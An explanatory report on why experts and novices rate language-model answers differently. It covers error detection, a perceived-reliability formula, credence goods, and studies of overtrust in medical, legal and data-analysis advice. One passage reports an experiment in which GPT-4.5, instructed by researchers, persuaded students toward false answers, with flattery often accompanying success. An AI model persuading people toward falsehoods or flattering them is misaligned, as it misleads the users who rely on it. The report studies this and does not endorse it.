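# Why users' ratings of language models depend on how much they know about the subject

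## What a usefulness rating says about a language model

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, will answer a question on almost any subject, but users disagree about how useful the answers are. Some of this disagreement seems to depend on how much users know about the subject, and many think least of a model on the subjects they know best. This matters because developers and researchers often measure usefulness through *usefulness ratings*, in which users give a score, choose between two answers or state an opinion. A high average rating may come from good answers, or from raters who could not tell that the answers were bad.

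In June 2025, technology blogger Terence Eden complained to a friend, a fairly senior person working on Google's Gemini, that AI Overviews (the summaries Google puts above its search results) were wrong every time, sometimes obviously and sometimes subtly. The friend constantly used them to look up technical terms and hardware specifications, and found them helpful. When Eden sent screenshots of some bad ones, the friend replied that Google was "seeing the opposite".

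At the friend's prompting, Eden then tried a task with a known right answer. Eden gave Gemini a decent scan of an old newspaper clipping about Halloween at an infants' school and asked for the text. The result read well but was inaccurate. For example, Gemini changed a description of the children from "enjoying stretching their imaginations" to "engaged in trying out all sorts of imaginations". Eden counted half a dozen mistakes in about 300 words, and probably spent more time correcting them than the model had saved. ChatGPT made up sentences too. Tesseract, a much older program for reading scanned text, did far better. Eden could be sure of these results only by comparing them with the clipping, and tax advice has no such original to check against.

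One of the blog's readers then put the same clipping through Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, and all three transcribed it perfectly at the first attempt. Another asked how large the image was and which exact model Eden had used. That reader had once received invented text from a service that shrank a long image until the words were illegible. So two people who argue about "Gemini" may be judging different output.

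A product's name doesn't tell users which model they are rating or how consistent its answers are. Willison (2026), a software developer, pointed out in April that ChatGPT's voice mode ran on a much older and weaker model than most people would assume. Even one product can give a right answer and then a wrong one to the same query seconds later, according to a New York Times story published in the Miami Herald as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*. For that story, the AI startup Oumi put over 4,000 factual test questions to Google and found 85% of the summaries accurate in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026. Google objected that the test contains mistakes and does not resemble real searches.

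If the figures are roughly right, bad luck alone can't explain Eden's "every time". When 15% of summaries are wrong, five in a row should all be wrong about once in 13,000 tries. Perhaps Eden asked harder questions, remembered the failures better, or applied a stricter standard. The standard makes a large difference. Oumi counted a summary as accurate if it gave the requested fact, but only 39% passed when Oumi also required the cited web pages to support every claim. An unsupported claim can still be true, but two honest readers could give very different reports on the same summaries if one applied the strict test and the other the lenient one.

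### What goes into the rating

Usefulness ratings depend partly on whether an answer is correct, but the effect may be small. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), people gave average usefulness ratings of about 5.5, and rated answers containing an error just 0.35 points below correct ones. We can't tell from these averages whether most people missed the errors or noticed them and didn't much mind.

A usefulness rating combines relevance, clarity and time saved in one number. It also depends on what the user could have managed alone, so a correct recipe for white sauce is of little use to a cook. Some researchers ask about these things separately. The questionnaire in *I don't know anything about laptops!* (2026), a study of a shopping chatbot, has separate items for relevance, helpfulness and accuracy. It lets people answer "I don't know" on accuracy, which is sensible because a first-time buyer may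 find advice helpful without knowing whether it is right. Scores on separate items can also follow different patterns. The 40 students in *ExPerT* (Park, Tark and Gong, 2026) gave nearly equal helpfulness scores across expertise levels, but their scores for whether the information suited their level ranged from 3.2 to 5.8 out of seven.

### Errors, and the errors people notice

*Domain expertise* is knowledge and practised skill in the subject of the question. A *novice*, or non-expert, has little of it. A pharmacist has domain expertise in drug interactions but may be a novice in tenancy law.

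Suppose the pharmacist and a neighbour with no medical training read the same 100 answers about drug interactions, and 10 of the answers are wrong.

- The *error rate*, e, is the share of answers that are wrong: here 10%.
- The *detection rate*, d, is the share of wrong answers that a user recognises as wrong. If the pharmacist catches 8 of the 10 and the neighbour catches 2, their rates are 80% and 20%.
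- The *false alarm rate*, f, is the share of right answers that a user takes to be wrong. Let both of them reject 3 of the 90 right answers, or about 3%.

*Perceived reliability* is the share of answers a user takes to be right:

perceived reliability = 1 − [e·d + (1 − e)·f]

The pharmacist rejects 11 answers and so perceives a reliability of 89%, while the neighbour rejects 5 and perceives 95%. The pharmacist's figure is close to the true 90% partly by luck, because two missed errors and three correct answers wrongly rejected nearly cancel.

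A low rating doesn't prove that the rater noticed the model's errors, because a suspicious rater may also reject right answers. If the neighbour, who knows no medicine, rejects 13 right answers instead of 3, perceived reliability drops to 85%, below the pharmacist's figure, even though the neighbour still misses eight errors in ten.

*Verification* means checking an answer before relying on it, using knowledge, sources, tests or a proof checker (a program that tests every step of a mathematical proof). Eden verified the scan by reading the clipping. Verification raises the detection rate but takes time, and any assessment of the model's worth should include that time.

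A user's *real gain* from a language model is how much better off they are with it than without it, counting errors they never notice. Their *perceived gain* is how much better off they think they are, with unnoticed errors counted as right answers. Suppose the model saves a tenant an hour on a letter to the landlord but gets the notice period wrong, and the tenant doesn't notice. The perceived gain is an hour, but the real gain may well be negative.

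Experts also misjudge how much AI tools help them, and not only because they miss errors. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) followed 16 programmers through 246 tasks on software projects they had worked on for about five years on average. The programmers were allowed to use AI tools on some tasks but not on others. They expected the tools to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they estimated that the tools had made them 20% faster, but the tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

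The slowdown finding is out of date. METR (2026), the AI evaluation group behind the trial, reported in February that the original programmers who returned for a second round took an estimated 18% less time on tasks with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The true speedup is probably larger, because many keen users refused to take part or held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. But self-reports are still doubtful. In a survey of technical workers that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group for the change in the value of their work, and METR suspects that they had the earlier trial in mind.

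### Knowing the subject and knowing the tool

Skill with AI is separate from domain expertise. *Mathematics Graduate Training in the Age of AI* (2026) describes expertise as specific to a domain and tied to organised knowledge. It describes AI literacy as a set of abilities for evaluating AI systems and working with them. A survey that asks people only how "advanced" they are as users doesn't distinguish the two, so readers can't tell which one its results reflect.

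The confusion matters because skill with AI could divide opinion on its own. The essay *Bimodal AI Beliefs* argues that casual users test a chatbot with tricky questions on something they know, catch a mistake and dismiss it as a toy, while practised users write better prompts, get better answers and learn to tolerate occasional errors. Two pharmacists with identical training could therefore disagree about how useful a chatbot is because one has more practice with AI.

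In *Human-AI Collaboration in Large Language Model-Integrated Building Energy Management Systems*, Jung, Jeon and Babon-Ayeng (2026) asked 85 people to use OpenAI's GPT-4o to find five changes of habit that would cut a household's energy bill, then compared their conclusions with a reference solution. Of 20 measures, only the share of the right appliances that people identified differed significantly between groups. The two groups with more AI skill scored 77% and 76%, and the two with less scored 69% and 63%. Subject knowledge gave no visible advantage. This evidence is weak because chance alone would produce about one significant result in 20 tests at the usual threshold. Participants also could not see the raw energy data, so those who knew the subject had little to check.

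One participant, who was good with AI but knew little about home energy, continued for ten turns, asked for tariffs and savings estimates, and never questioned recommendations that did not fit the model's own analysis of the data. The final list matched 20% of the reference solution. Another participant, who was strong in both areas, rejected a suggestion about the refrigerator, proposed ceiling fans, and matched all of it. These two cases suggest that subject knowledge helps, but a third participant, who was weak in both areas, matched 80% in four turns because the model's first answer happened to be good.

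All of those participants rated their own knowledge and skill, and such self-ratings seem less reliable for skill with AI than for subject knowledge. *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026) pooled three studies and found almost no correlation between how people rate their AI literacy and how they do on a test of it (r = .055), though all three studies came from one research programme. Self-ratings of subject knowledge matched test scores better in Park and colleagues' study, where self-described novices averaged between 5.1 and 5.8 out of 9 on quizzes about their tasks, and self-described proficient and expert students averaged above 7. Measuring AI literacy by self-rating instead of a test may even reverse a result. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), people who rated their own AI literacy higher relied more on the model, whereas earlier research with objective tests had found that less literate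 people were more receptive to AI.

### Four explanations for the gap

Experts do not always give lower ratings than other users. *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (Wang, Keedy and colleagues, 2025) surveyed therapists and general users, and both groups preferred AI answers to therapists' answers. Where experts' ratings do differ from other users', the difference may depend on the level of the answer. *Speaking the Right Language* (Palta, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2025) analysed 25,033 conversations with Microsoft's Copilot from June 2024. Satisfaction fell as the user's expertise rose above the level of the answer, while users at every level of expertise tended to be satisfied with proficient or expert answers. These are correlations, and a language model estimated both expertise and satisfaction from the transcripts, so the users did not give these ratings themselves. The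 model classified 64% of users as novices and under 7% as proficient or expert. If those labels are roughly right, an average rating over all users mostly reflects the views of novices.

Four explanations for the gap compete, though nothing stops several of them from being true at once.

- Experts see errors that other users miss. Rupert (2026), a blogger, describes AI as sounding like a genius until the conversation reaches a subject the user knows.
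- Partial knowledge is where a model helps most, because such users can follow and check an answer that they could not have produced.
- Experts and novices receive different answers. The essay *LLM Shibboleths determine AI effectiveness* (2025) attributes this to vocabulary: a question in a professional's words draws a professional's answer.
- Experts and novices judge by different standards, so that an answer full enough for one is shallow to the other.

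Ratings from everyday use can't show whether experts and novices rate language models differently because they receive different answers or because they judge the same answer differently. The model, the question and the answer all change with the user. If the different answers cause the gap in ratings, it should disappear when an expert and a novice rate the same answer.

If the gap between novices' and experts' ratings comes from missed errors, it should appear on wrong answers and disappear on right ones, provided that both groups mistake right answers for wrong ones equally often. It should also close once they learn whether the answer was correct. The questionnaire in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) is suited to checking this because it asks people for their impression of a chatbot before and after they learn whether its answer was correct. A novice who missed an error should give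 a much lower second rating, while an expert who caught it should give nearly the same rating both times.

The other two explanations allow experts and novices to rate even a perfectly correct answer differently. If the gap comes from partial knowledge, ratings should peak at intermediate expertise and vary with how well each person would have done without the model. If it comes from different standards, ratings need not peak there. An expert could mark a correct answer down for leaving out exceptions, and continue to do so after learning that every statement in it was true, but still agree with the novice if both rated only accuracy.

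## The view that experts see errors other users miss

If two people read the same answers and only one can check them, the other will tend to rate the model higher. *Large Language Models and User Trust* (2024), a paper about healthcare, contrasts subject experts, who compare an answer with clinical standards and correct it, with people who ask because they lack the expertise and may accept a persuasive falsehood as fact. In the strongest version of this view, the expert will find more faults even if both people read with equal care, apply the same standard and report honestly.

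### How missed errors raise perceived reliability

The formula for perceived reliability comes from counting what a user rejects. If a model gives N answers, of which e·N are wrong, the user rejects d·e·N wrong answers and, by mistake, f·(1 − e)·N right ones. Dividing by N gives the share rejected, e·d + (1 − e)·f. If the user takes everything else to be right, then

perceived reliability = 1 − [e·d + (1 − e)·f]

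If a fifth of the answers are wrong (e = 0.20) and nobody rejects a right answer (f = 0), the formula simplifies to 1 − e·d.

| User | Detection rate | Errors noticed in 100 answers | Perceived reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 0.1 | 2 | 98% |
| Intermediate | 0.6 | 12 | 88% |
| Expert | 0.9 | 18 | 82% |

The model's true accuracy is 80%, so even the expert rates it slightly too high. The novice accepts 18 wrong answers and thinks the model is nearly perfect.

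The novice's figure exceeds the expert's by the error rate e times the difference in their detection rates: 0.20 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.16, or 16 points. The gap therefore shrinks as models make fewer errors. If the error rate fell from 15% to 9%, as Oumi found for Google's AI summaries, the gap between the same two users would fall from 12 points to about 7.

The gap between the error rates that experts and novices perceive need not shrink as models improve, if the remaining errors are harder for novices to spot. Suppose an early model is wrong 20% of the time, and many of its mistakes are crude. If a novice catches half of the mistakes and an expert catches 90%, the novice sees an error rate of 10% and the expert sees 18%, a gap of 8 points. A later model makes half as many mistakes, all of them subtle. If the novice now catches only 10% of them and the expert still catches 90%, they see error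 rates of 1% and 9%, and the gap is still 8 points. But the gap must eventually shrink if models keep improving, because it can't exceed the error rate even when experts catch every mistake and novices catch none. If a model is wrong 2% of the time, missed errors explain at most a two-point difference in perceived reliability.

The effect of differences in false alarms has no such limit. Their weight in the formula is 1 − e, which grows as models improve. At the same 2% error rate, an expert whose rate of wrongly rejecting right answers is 3 percentage points higher than a novice's will see the model as almost 3 points less reliable for that reason alone. So if experts continue to rate a very accurate model much lower than novices do, the errors novices miss are probably not the main reason.

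The most doubtful step in the derivation is the assumption that users take an answer to be right whenever they notice no error in it. A novice who noticed 2 errors in 100 answers, and knew that they usually catch one in ten, would estimate that there were 20 errors and arrive at the true accuracy of 80%. The view therefore holds only if novices overlook how much they miss, and some people don't overlook it. One participant in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), an interview-style study of people who had encountered invented answers, said they would never trust ChatGPT on important and complex questions in areas they knew nothing about.

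### What a novice has to go on

Philosophers debated this problem long before chatbots existed. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argued that a layperson who could not do the research behind a belief, and cannot assess or perhaps even understand the evidence, can still hold it rationally if they have good reasons to think that an expert has good reasons for it. Otherwise, a very large share of people's beliefs in any complex culture would be irrational. In most cases, then, a rational layperson should defer to experts.

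A layperson who defers to an expert can't do much to check the expert. Hardwig thought that the right questions might expose a few quacks, but only the more obvious ones. To find out whether a doctor is incompetent, a patient would generally have to know what doctors know. In this report's terms, the patient's detection rate is low, and asking more questions won't raise it much.

Experts can also miss errors in subjects close to their own. Hardwig describes a physics paper with 99 authors and notes that many authors of such a paper won't know how a given number in it was produced. A detection rate of 90% may therefore hold only within a narrow specialism. A cardiologist who asks a chatbot about skin disease may detect errors at a rate closer to that of the intermediate user in the table.

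Hardwig's defence of deference also requires that when one person relies on a second who relies on a third, somebody at the end of the chain has the evidence. Chatbots may not meet this condition, and their users often can't tell whether there is such a person behind a particular sentence. A citation helps only if the cited page supports the claim, and most of Google's summaries failed when Oumi tested this.

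Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, thought that Hardwig had underestimated novices, and looked for evidence they could use when two experts disagree. Most chatbot users have only one adviser, but they can look for the same five kinds of evidence: the adviser's arguments, agreement from others, credentials, signs of bias and a track record.

Experts often argue from premises that Goldman calls *esoteric*, meaning that novices can't tell whether they are true. But if one expert in a debate rebuts every point and the other leaves rebuttals unanswered, a novice can infer that the first probably knows more. Goldman was warier of treating quick, smooth replies as a sign of expertise, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses give them too. Chatbots almost always reply quickly and smoothly, so this sign is nearly useless to their users.

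An experiment supports Goldman's caution. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had 123 students discuss science and reasoning questions with GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model since withdrawn, and instructed the model to argue for a particular answer. On the last question, which the student felt unsure about, the model always disagreed with the student. It persuaded 82% of students when its answer was false and 76% when it was true. The difference could easily be chance, but true arguments had no visible advantage. Across all four experiments in the paper, true answers had an advantage only when people were already very confident. This fits the view that knowledge protects users, though confidence is not the same as knowledge.

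A second adviser's agreement supports the first adviser's opinion only if the second is more likely to agree when the first is right than when the first is wrong. In Goldman's example, a guru's followers believe whatever the guru believes, so the agreement of even a thousand followers adds no further support.

Suppose one chatbot is right 80% of the time, and when it is right, a second chatbot gives the same answer 95% of the time. If the second repeats only 10% of the first one's mistakes, their agreement raises the chance of a right answer from 80% to 97%. If it repeats 60% of them, perhaps because both were trained on much the same text, agreement raises the chance only to 86%. A novice can easily ask three chatbots, but has no easy way to find out how often they repeat each other's mistakes. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that siding with the majority is often a bad idea,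 but argues that Goldman's principle about advisers who aren't independent is not true in general.

Goldman treats a degree or licence as a sign that other experts have tested and approved someone. Published test scores give chatbot users similar evidence, especially when specialists wrote the questions. A score may give a fair idea of a model's error rate on questions like those in the test, but it won't help a user identify which answers are wrong. The tested model may also differ from the one used in the product.

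**Bias.** Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies with nonprofit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Novices can often find out easily about money. Chatbot users know that a company wants them to come back, which is a reason to be suspicious of praise. Even so, flattery was the tactic that most often accompanied successful persuasion in the experiments by Jones and colleagues. Knowing this motive is less help with a wrong date or dose, since the company gains nothing from either.

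Goldman thinks an adviser's track record may be a novice's best evidence, because some questions that are hard for a novice become easy to answer later. In 2001 few people could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but on that day anyone there can look up and see. Someone who can't repair an air conditioner can still tell whether it works after the repair. An adviser who is repeatedly right about such things must know something, even if the novice never learns what. Frequent chatbot users can build up a longer track record for a chatbot than a juror could ever get for an expert witness, but it covers only the answers they eventually got to check.

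### Answers that nobody checks later

Users can't check some answers even after acting on them. Economists call goods with this property *credence goods*, a term from *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973). *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) explains how the term extended an older classification. Buyers inspect *search goods*, such as clothes, before they pay. They learn the quality of *experience goods*, such as wine, by consuming them, but may never learn the quality of a credence good.

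Emons (1997), in *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts*, gives the example of a car's brake shoes. New ones work equally well whether or not the old ones needed replacing, so a good result doesn't show that the mechanic's advice was good. A bad result can also mislead, since a wisdom tooth may start to hurt even though it was in perfect condition at the last check-up and the dentist did nothing wrong.

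A chatbot's answer can be any of these three kinds of goods, depending on who reads it. A pharmacist can check a claim about a drug interaction before using it. A home cook learns whether a recipe is good after making it. A tenant who reads in a chatbot's answer that a lease clause is unenforceable, and never has to test this, may go on believing it even if it is wrong. If experts and other users give different ratings because other users miss errors, the gap should be widest on questions like the tenant's.

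But people don't automatically trust what they can't check. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) observe in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* that even after paying the bill, customers worry that a repair was unnecessary. Erlei (2025) tested this in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, with language models as the sellers. Consumers had either a big or a small problem but didn't know which. The expert knew, and could sell them the wrong treatment or overcharge them. When the rules did not oblige experts to solve the problem, people were generally less willing to approach a language model than a human expert.

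In that game, everyone knew that the expert could profit by cheating. People who ask a chatbot about a lease are probably thinking about mistakes instead, if they think about its faults at all. Still, the result counts against the simplest form of the view, because people who couldn't judge the service avoided it. People who miss errors give high ratings only if they start with some trust and keep it.

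### Forgetting what you know

The novelist Michael Crichton gave a popular explanation of how people keep their trust. *Why Speculate?* (Crichton, 2002), a speech about the media, describes a reader who opens a newspaper to a story on a subject they know well. The story is full of errors and may even reverse cause and effect, as if wet streets caused rain. The reader is exasperated or amused, then turns to the foreign news and reads it as though it were more accurate. Crichton called this the Gell-Mann amnesia effect because he had once discussed it with the physicist Murray Gell-Mann, and joked that a famous name would make the idea seem more important.

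Nielsen, in *The “A” in “AI” Stands For Amnesia*, applies the idea to chatbots, saying that people find several errors in an answer, start a new chat, and trust the next answer anyway. If that is right, the gap between experts and novices also exists within each person. A pharmacist who distrusts a chatbot on drug interactions may still rely on it for a question about tenancy law. Experts' low opinions of chatbots in their own fields would not make them sceptical of chatbots in general, because everyone is a novice about most subjects.

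Crichton offered no evidence, but there is some now, and it suggests that people forget only partly. In the controlled simulations of *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), users whose belief in an AI system's reliability was 10 points higher after one task started the next with a belief 3 to 4 points higher. If they forgot completely, that difference would be zero. If the pharmacist and the neighbour ended up 16 points apart about drug interactions, they might begin about 5 or 6 points apart on tenancy law. Part of this gap could exist simply because some people are more trusting on every subject.

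In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, 49% of participants reported that encountering invented answers had not changed their trust, 20% reported a minor fall and 31% a significant loss. Although the 49% resemble Crichton's newspaper readers, many of them may have expected mistakes all along, since only 3% of participants expressed unrestricted trust. Someone who already assumes that a chatbot is sometimes wrong has no reason to trust it less each time it makes a mistake.

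### Is it a mistake to trust the next answer?

Crichton assumed that a reader who finds errors in one newspaper article should distrust the rest of the paper, and compared this with the legal maxim that a witness who is false in one thing is false in everything. This inference works only if reliability in one field is correlated with reliability in another. Suppose a user expects a chatbot to be wrong 10% of the time in a typical field but finds it wrong 20% of the time in their own. If error rates in different fields are unrelated, the best guess for any other field is still 10%. If they are perfectly correlated and vary by the same amount, the best guess is 20%. With a correlation of 0.35, it is 13.5%.

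*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* included tasks from objectively unrelated domains. Users should have carried nothing over between these domains, but they carried over 3 or 4 points in every 10. They made the opposite mistake from Crichton's reader by using information they should have ignored.

Errors that a user finds in a model's answers on a familiar subject are probably some reason to trust its answers on other subjects less. Different journalists write a newspaper's physics story and its foreign news, but one model may answer a user's questions on both subjects, with the same tendency to state guesses confidently or express doubt. However, the model may have been trained on a great deal of good text about one subject and very little about the other. The correlation between its accuracy in the two subjects has to be measured, and it may differ between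 models.

People seem to be poor at predicting from a model's answer to one question how well it will answer another. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) collected 19,000 examples of people making such predictions. According to the summary of this research in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), people make them well about other people and poorly about language models. They also expect questions that are hard for humans to be hard for models. That expectation could lead an expert to trust a model too much or too little. A chemist who sees a model solve a hard problem may stop checking its arithmetic, and one who sees it make a schoolchild's mistake may wrongly assume that it can't do anything harder.

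Experts also have a good reason to trust a chatbot more outside their own field, because they ask easier questions there. The pharmacist may ask about a rare interaction between three drugs at work, and about an ordinary notice period at home. The model is probably weaker on the first question, whatever its average accuracy in each field, so the pharmacist can reasonably expect fewer errors at home even after finding some at work.

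Differences in question difficulty can also make missed errors look more important than they are. Suppose the model is wrong on 20% of an expert's hard questions but only 5% of a novice's basic ones. With the detection rates used above, the model appears 82% reliable to the expert and 99.5% reliable to the novice, a gap of 17.5 points. If the novice detected errors at the expert's rate, the model would appear 95.5% reliable to them. The errors the novice missed therefore account for only 4 points of the gap, and the difference in questions accounts for the other 13.5.

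### When novices find out

One objection is that people can learn that an answer was wrong without understanding it. If the code crashes or the cake sinks, the novice trusts the model less next time. Goldman's point about track records and the experiments by Jones and colleagues both support this, provided that the novice finds out about the error.

Some participants had a series of conversations with a model that was always right, and others with one that was always wrong. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they later followed the reliable model 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without that feedback, they followed the reliable model 38% of the time and the unreliable one 48%. The early conversations were about questions on which people felt confident, so they had some chance to notice the unreliable model's errors, but apparently that wasn't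 enough to make them follow it less than the reliable one.

How much users can learn from the results of following a chatbot's advice therefore depends on the subject. Feedback can be almost immediate for a spreadsheet formula, a recipe or a dripping tap. Jones and colleagues point out that it may come late for financial, dietary or career advice. Someone who doesn't get a job can't easily tell whether the chatbot's advice on the application was to blame, because so much else affects the result. On many historical, political and personal questions, users never see a result that shows whether the answer was right.

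Even quick feedback can be incomplete. A crash exposes a fault in a program, but a program that runs may still round prices incorrectly or leave customers' data open to strangers. A novice programmer can detect crashes by running the program, so in that respect it is an experience good. It is a credence good with respect to the other faults, because the novice can't detect them even after using it.

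To include this in the formula, let v be the share of initially missed errors that later come to light. The detection rate then rises from d to d + (1 − d)·v. If 80% of missed errors eventually show up, the novice in the table goes from a detection rate of 0.1 to 0.82, and perceived reliability falls from 98% to about 84%, close to the expert's 82%. If none do, it stays at 98%. So the view predicts a small gap between experts' and novices' ratings of a cake recipe, where the cake sinks if the recipe is wrong, and a large gap for a lease whose terms are never tested. This difference appears only if people give their ratings after seeing the consequences, because a novice who rates a recipe before baking has not yet had a chance to discover the errors they missed.

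Simian Words argues in *The generation vs verification delta explains why LLM's are useful* that users can often check an answer at once, because recognising a good answer takes less effort than producing one. The blogger was trying to remember a word, asked ChatGPT, and recognised "confers" without having to look it up. The example is a fair reply to the claim that chatbots are useless because their answers need checking, but the blogger already knew the word. The post lists data engineering as work where answers are often right but hard to check, and tentatively suggests that relationship advice is both unreliable and hard to check.

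Learning that a model was wrong may also lower its rating less than expected. At the end of their first experiment, in which everyone received feedback, Jones and colleagues asked students how likely they would be to follow the adviser in a real situation, on a seven-point scale. The adviser that had been right on all four early questions scored 4.1, and the one that had been wrong on all four scored 2.5. The adviser that had been wrong on two scored 3.9, only slightly less than the reliable one, even though students had noticed its errors. They gave it 4.6 out of seven for how often it said something wrong, compared with 3.0 for the reliable adviser.

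## Whether non-experts can tell wrong answers from right ones

If experts rate language models lower because other users miss errors, then non-experts must catch few of them. The examples so far assumed that non-experts notice one or two wrong answers in ten. In experiments, the share of non-experts who caught an error has ranged from none to about three quarters, and seems to depend mostly on the kind of error.

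### Answers read without knowing the author

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) collected 150 medical questions and doctors' replies from the online health service HealthTap, then used a language model to generate a second set of replies. Four physicians judged whether each of the model's replies was accurate, answering yes, maybe or no. Based on their combined verdicts, 56% of the replies had high accuracy and 44% had low accuracy.

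*People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (NEJM AI, 2025) reports an experiment in which 96 non-experts each read ten replies without knowing who had written them. On average, they rated the model's low-accuracy replies about as valid, trustworthy and complete as the doctors' replies. They were also about as inclined to follow the low-accuracy replies as the doctors', even when the advice could do harm.

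The grading doesn't quite support the claim that people missed errors. Four physicians judged whether each reply was accurate. A yes counted three points, a maybe two and a no one, and a total of nine or less made a reply "low accuracy". That group therefore included any reply that one physician called accurate and the other three marked maybe. A lay reader who accepted such a reply may not have missed an error.

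The doctors' replies were also a weak standard of comparison, because they were short forum posts and some were badly garbled. One user asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no and explained that the usual cause is a collapsed lung, which needs a drainage tube. The model wrote that surgery might help but was not guaranteed to. Its reply is so vague that a reader who doesn't know the condition has almost nothing to object to.

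Comparing ratings of the model's good and bad replies is a better test, and readers probably did prefer the good ones slightly. The high-accuracy replies scored significantly above the doctors', while the low-accuracy ones scored about the same as the doctors' or slightly higher. The model is several generations old, so the 44% figure doesn't apply to current chatbots, but lay readers' medical knowledge has presumably changed much less.

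In another experiment, Shekar and colleagues asked 98 people to guess whether a doctor or a model had written each reply. Participants were right between 50% and 53% of the time, no better than chance, and were about as confident when wrong as when right. However, recognising an author is a different skill from recognising an error, and people can have the first without benefiting much from it. *Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2024) reports three experiments on legal advice with 288 people in total. Participants could tell a language model's advice from a lawyer's more often than chance, but they were more willing to act on the model's advice when the source was hidden.

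One of the legal questions was about a neighbour whose builder had arrived with a digger and seemed about to knock the house down "accidentally", without permission. The lawyer replied that demolition needs planning permission under section 57 of the Town and Country Planning Act 1990. The model cited section 196, on demolition in conservation areas, although the question didn't mention a conservation area. Both replies cite a specific section of the same Act, and a lay reader has no obvious reason to prefer one. These experiments measured how willing people were to act on the advice and whether they could tell who wrote it, so they can't show how often people would have acted on a mistake.

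### An error that makes the result look better

In data analysis, a mistake can make the work look more successful. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), Ma, Koedinger and colleagues gave 20 professionals at a large technology company the same task and the same AI agent, GitHub Copilot running Claude Sonnet 4.6. Five were data scientists, and the rest were software engineers, product managers and designers. The task, taken from a real hiring test for data scientists, was to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company and present it in a notebook, a document that combines code, results and explanation. Participants had 30 minutes, whereas job applicants had several days but no AI.

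The dataset did not record who had left, as the instructions stated, so anyone who wanted to train a model had to invent a substitute for that record. Without guidance, the agent used certain measurements to label people as leavers, then trained a model to predict the label from the same measurements. This is *label leakage*, in which information about the answer gets into the data the model uses to predict it.

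Suppose a company records only how many hours a week people work after hours, and the agent labels everyone above ten as a leaver.

| Employee | After-hours work | Invented label | Model's prediction | What really happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 14 hours | leaves | leaves | stayed |
| Ben | 12 hours | leaves | leaves | left |
| Chloe | 4 hours | stays | stays | left |
| Dev | 3 hours | stays | stays | stayed |

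The model only has to learn the ten-hour rule, so it matches all four labels and scores 100%. It is right about two of the four real people, the same as a coin toss would be on average. The notebook doesn't show this, because the last column isn't in the data. When Ma and colleagues tried the task with a single prompt, the reported accuracy of the agent's circular models was about 90% or more. Someone who doesn't ask where the labels came from will mistake that for success.

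Fifteen participants got as far as training a model, and 11 of them had leakage in their notebooks without noticing it. A survey of experience, practice and confidence in data science classed seven of the 11 as novices and four as experts. Only two participants showed that they had spotted or deliberately avoided leakage, and both were data scientists in the expert group.

The figure of zero out of 11 covers only faulty notebooks, so it excludes anyone who noticed the leakage while working and avoided it. A fairer comparison includes everyone who trained a model. Two of the six experts recognised the circularity, and none of the nine novices did. Even this is weak evidence that expertise helps. If expertise made no difference and two of the 15 happened to notice, both would be experts about one time in seven.

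Experts did understand their own work better. They averaged 51% on questions about the model they had built and the data behind it, while novices averaged 22%. Four of seven experts could explain which measurements their model used, compared with only one of ten novices. But some failures had little to do with expertise. Three of the eight experts and five of the 12 novices couldn't say whether the dataset recorded who had left, even though they had been told at the start.

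Careful reading did not make up for missing knowledge. Two designers tried to read the agent's work closely, but one admitted to being unable to "really pick out issues", and their notebooks both scored 38% for validity. Two other novices had AI check its own work. Both finished every required part, but neither found the leakage. Even the language model that helped Ma and colleagues grade the notebooks sometimes missed it, and the human graders had to correct the marks.

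Participants who trusted AI more at the start were more confident in their output at the end (a correlation of 0.68) and more satisfied with the AI (0.53), but their notebooks were not detectably more complete or valid. A satisfaction score from these users would have been a better measure of their initial attitude than of their work. Experts in this group also tended to trust AI more than novices did, the opposite of what one would expect from the missed-errors view. Part of that link comes from how expertise was measured, because the survey gave credit for frequent AI-assisted work.

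### High ratings without an answer key

High ratings from novices don't necessarily mean that they missed errors, because the outputs may have been correct. In *Beyond Correctness*, Shakiba and Chaffey (2026) analysed journals in which 145 first-year software engineering students recorded 962 exchanges with AI tools. The students rated 790 of the outputs (82.2%) as perfect, 167 as having minor flaws and five as having major errors. Nobody independently measured whether the outputs were correct, so the ratings don't show how many errors the students missed.

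The students reported a correctness problem in 29 cases, or 3% of all outputs. It is impossible to tell from the journals whether the tool was wrong 3% of the time and the students caught every error, or it was wrong 30% of the time and they caught a tenth of them. "Perfect" was also the easier rating to give, because students who gave any lower rating had to describe what they did about the problem. Only 25 of the 145 students ever used both "perfect" and "minor flaws", which suggests that many were rating out of habit, although some may have recorded too few exchanges to need both.

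The students marked down 172 outputs, 74% of them for being too generic, incomplete, needlessly complex or outside the scope of the project. First-year students may know little about software engineering, but they know what their own project is for, so they can notice that an answer doesn't suit it even if they can't judge whether the answer is technically sound.

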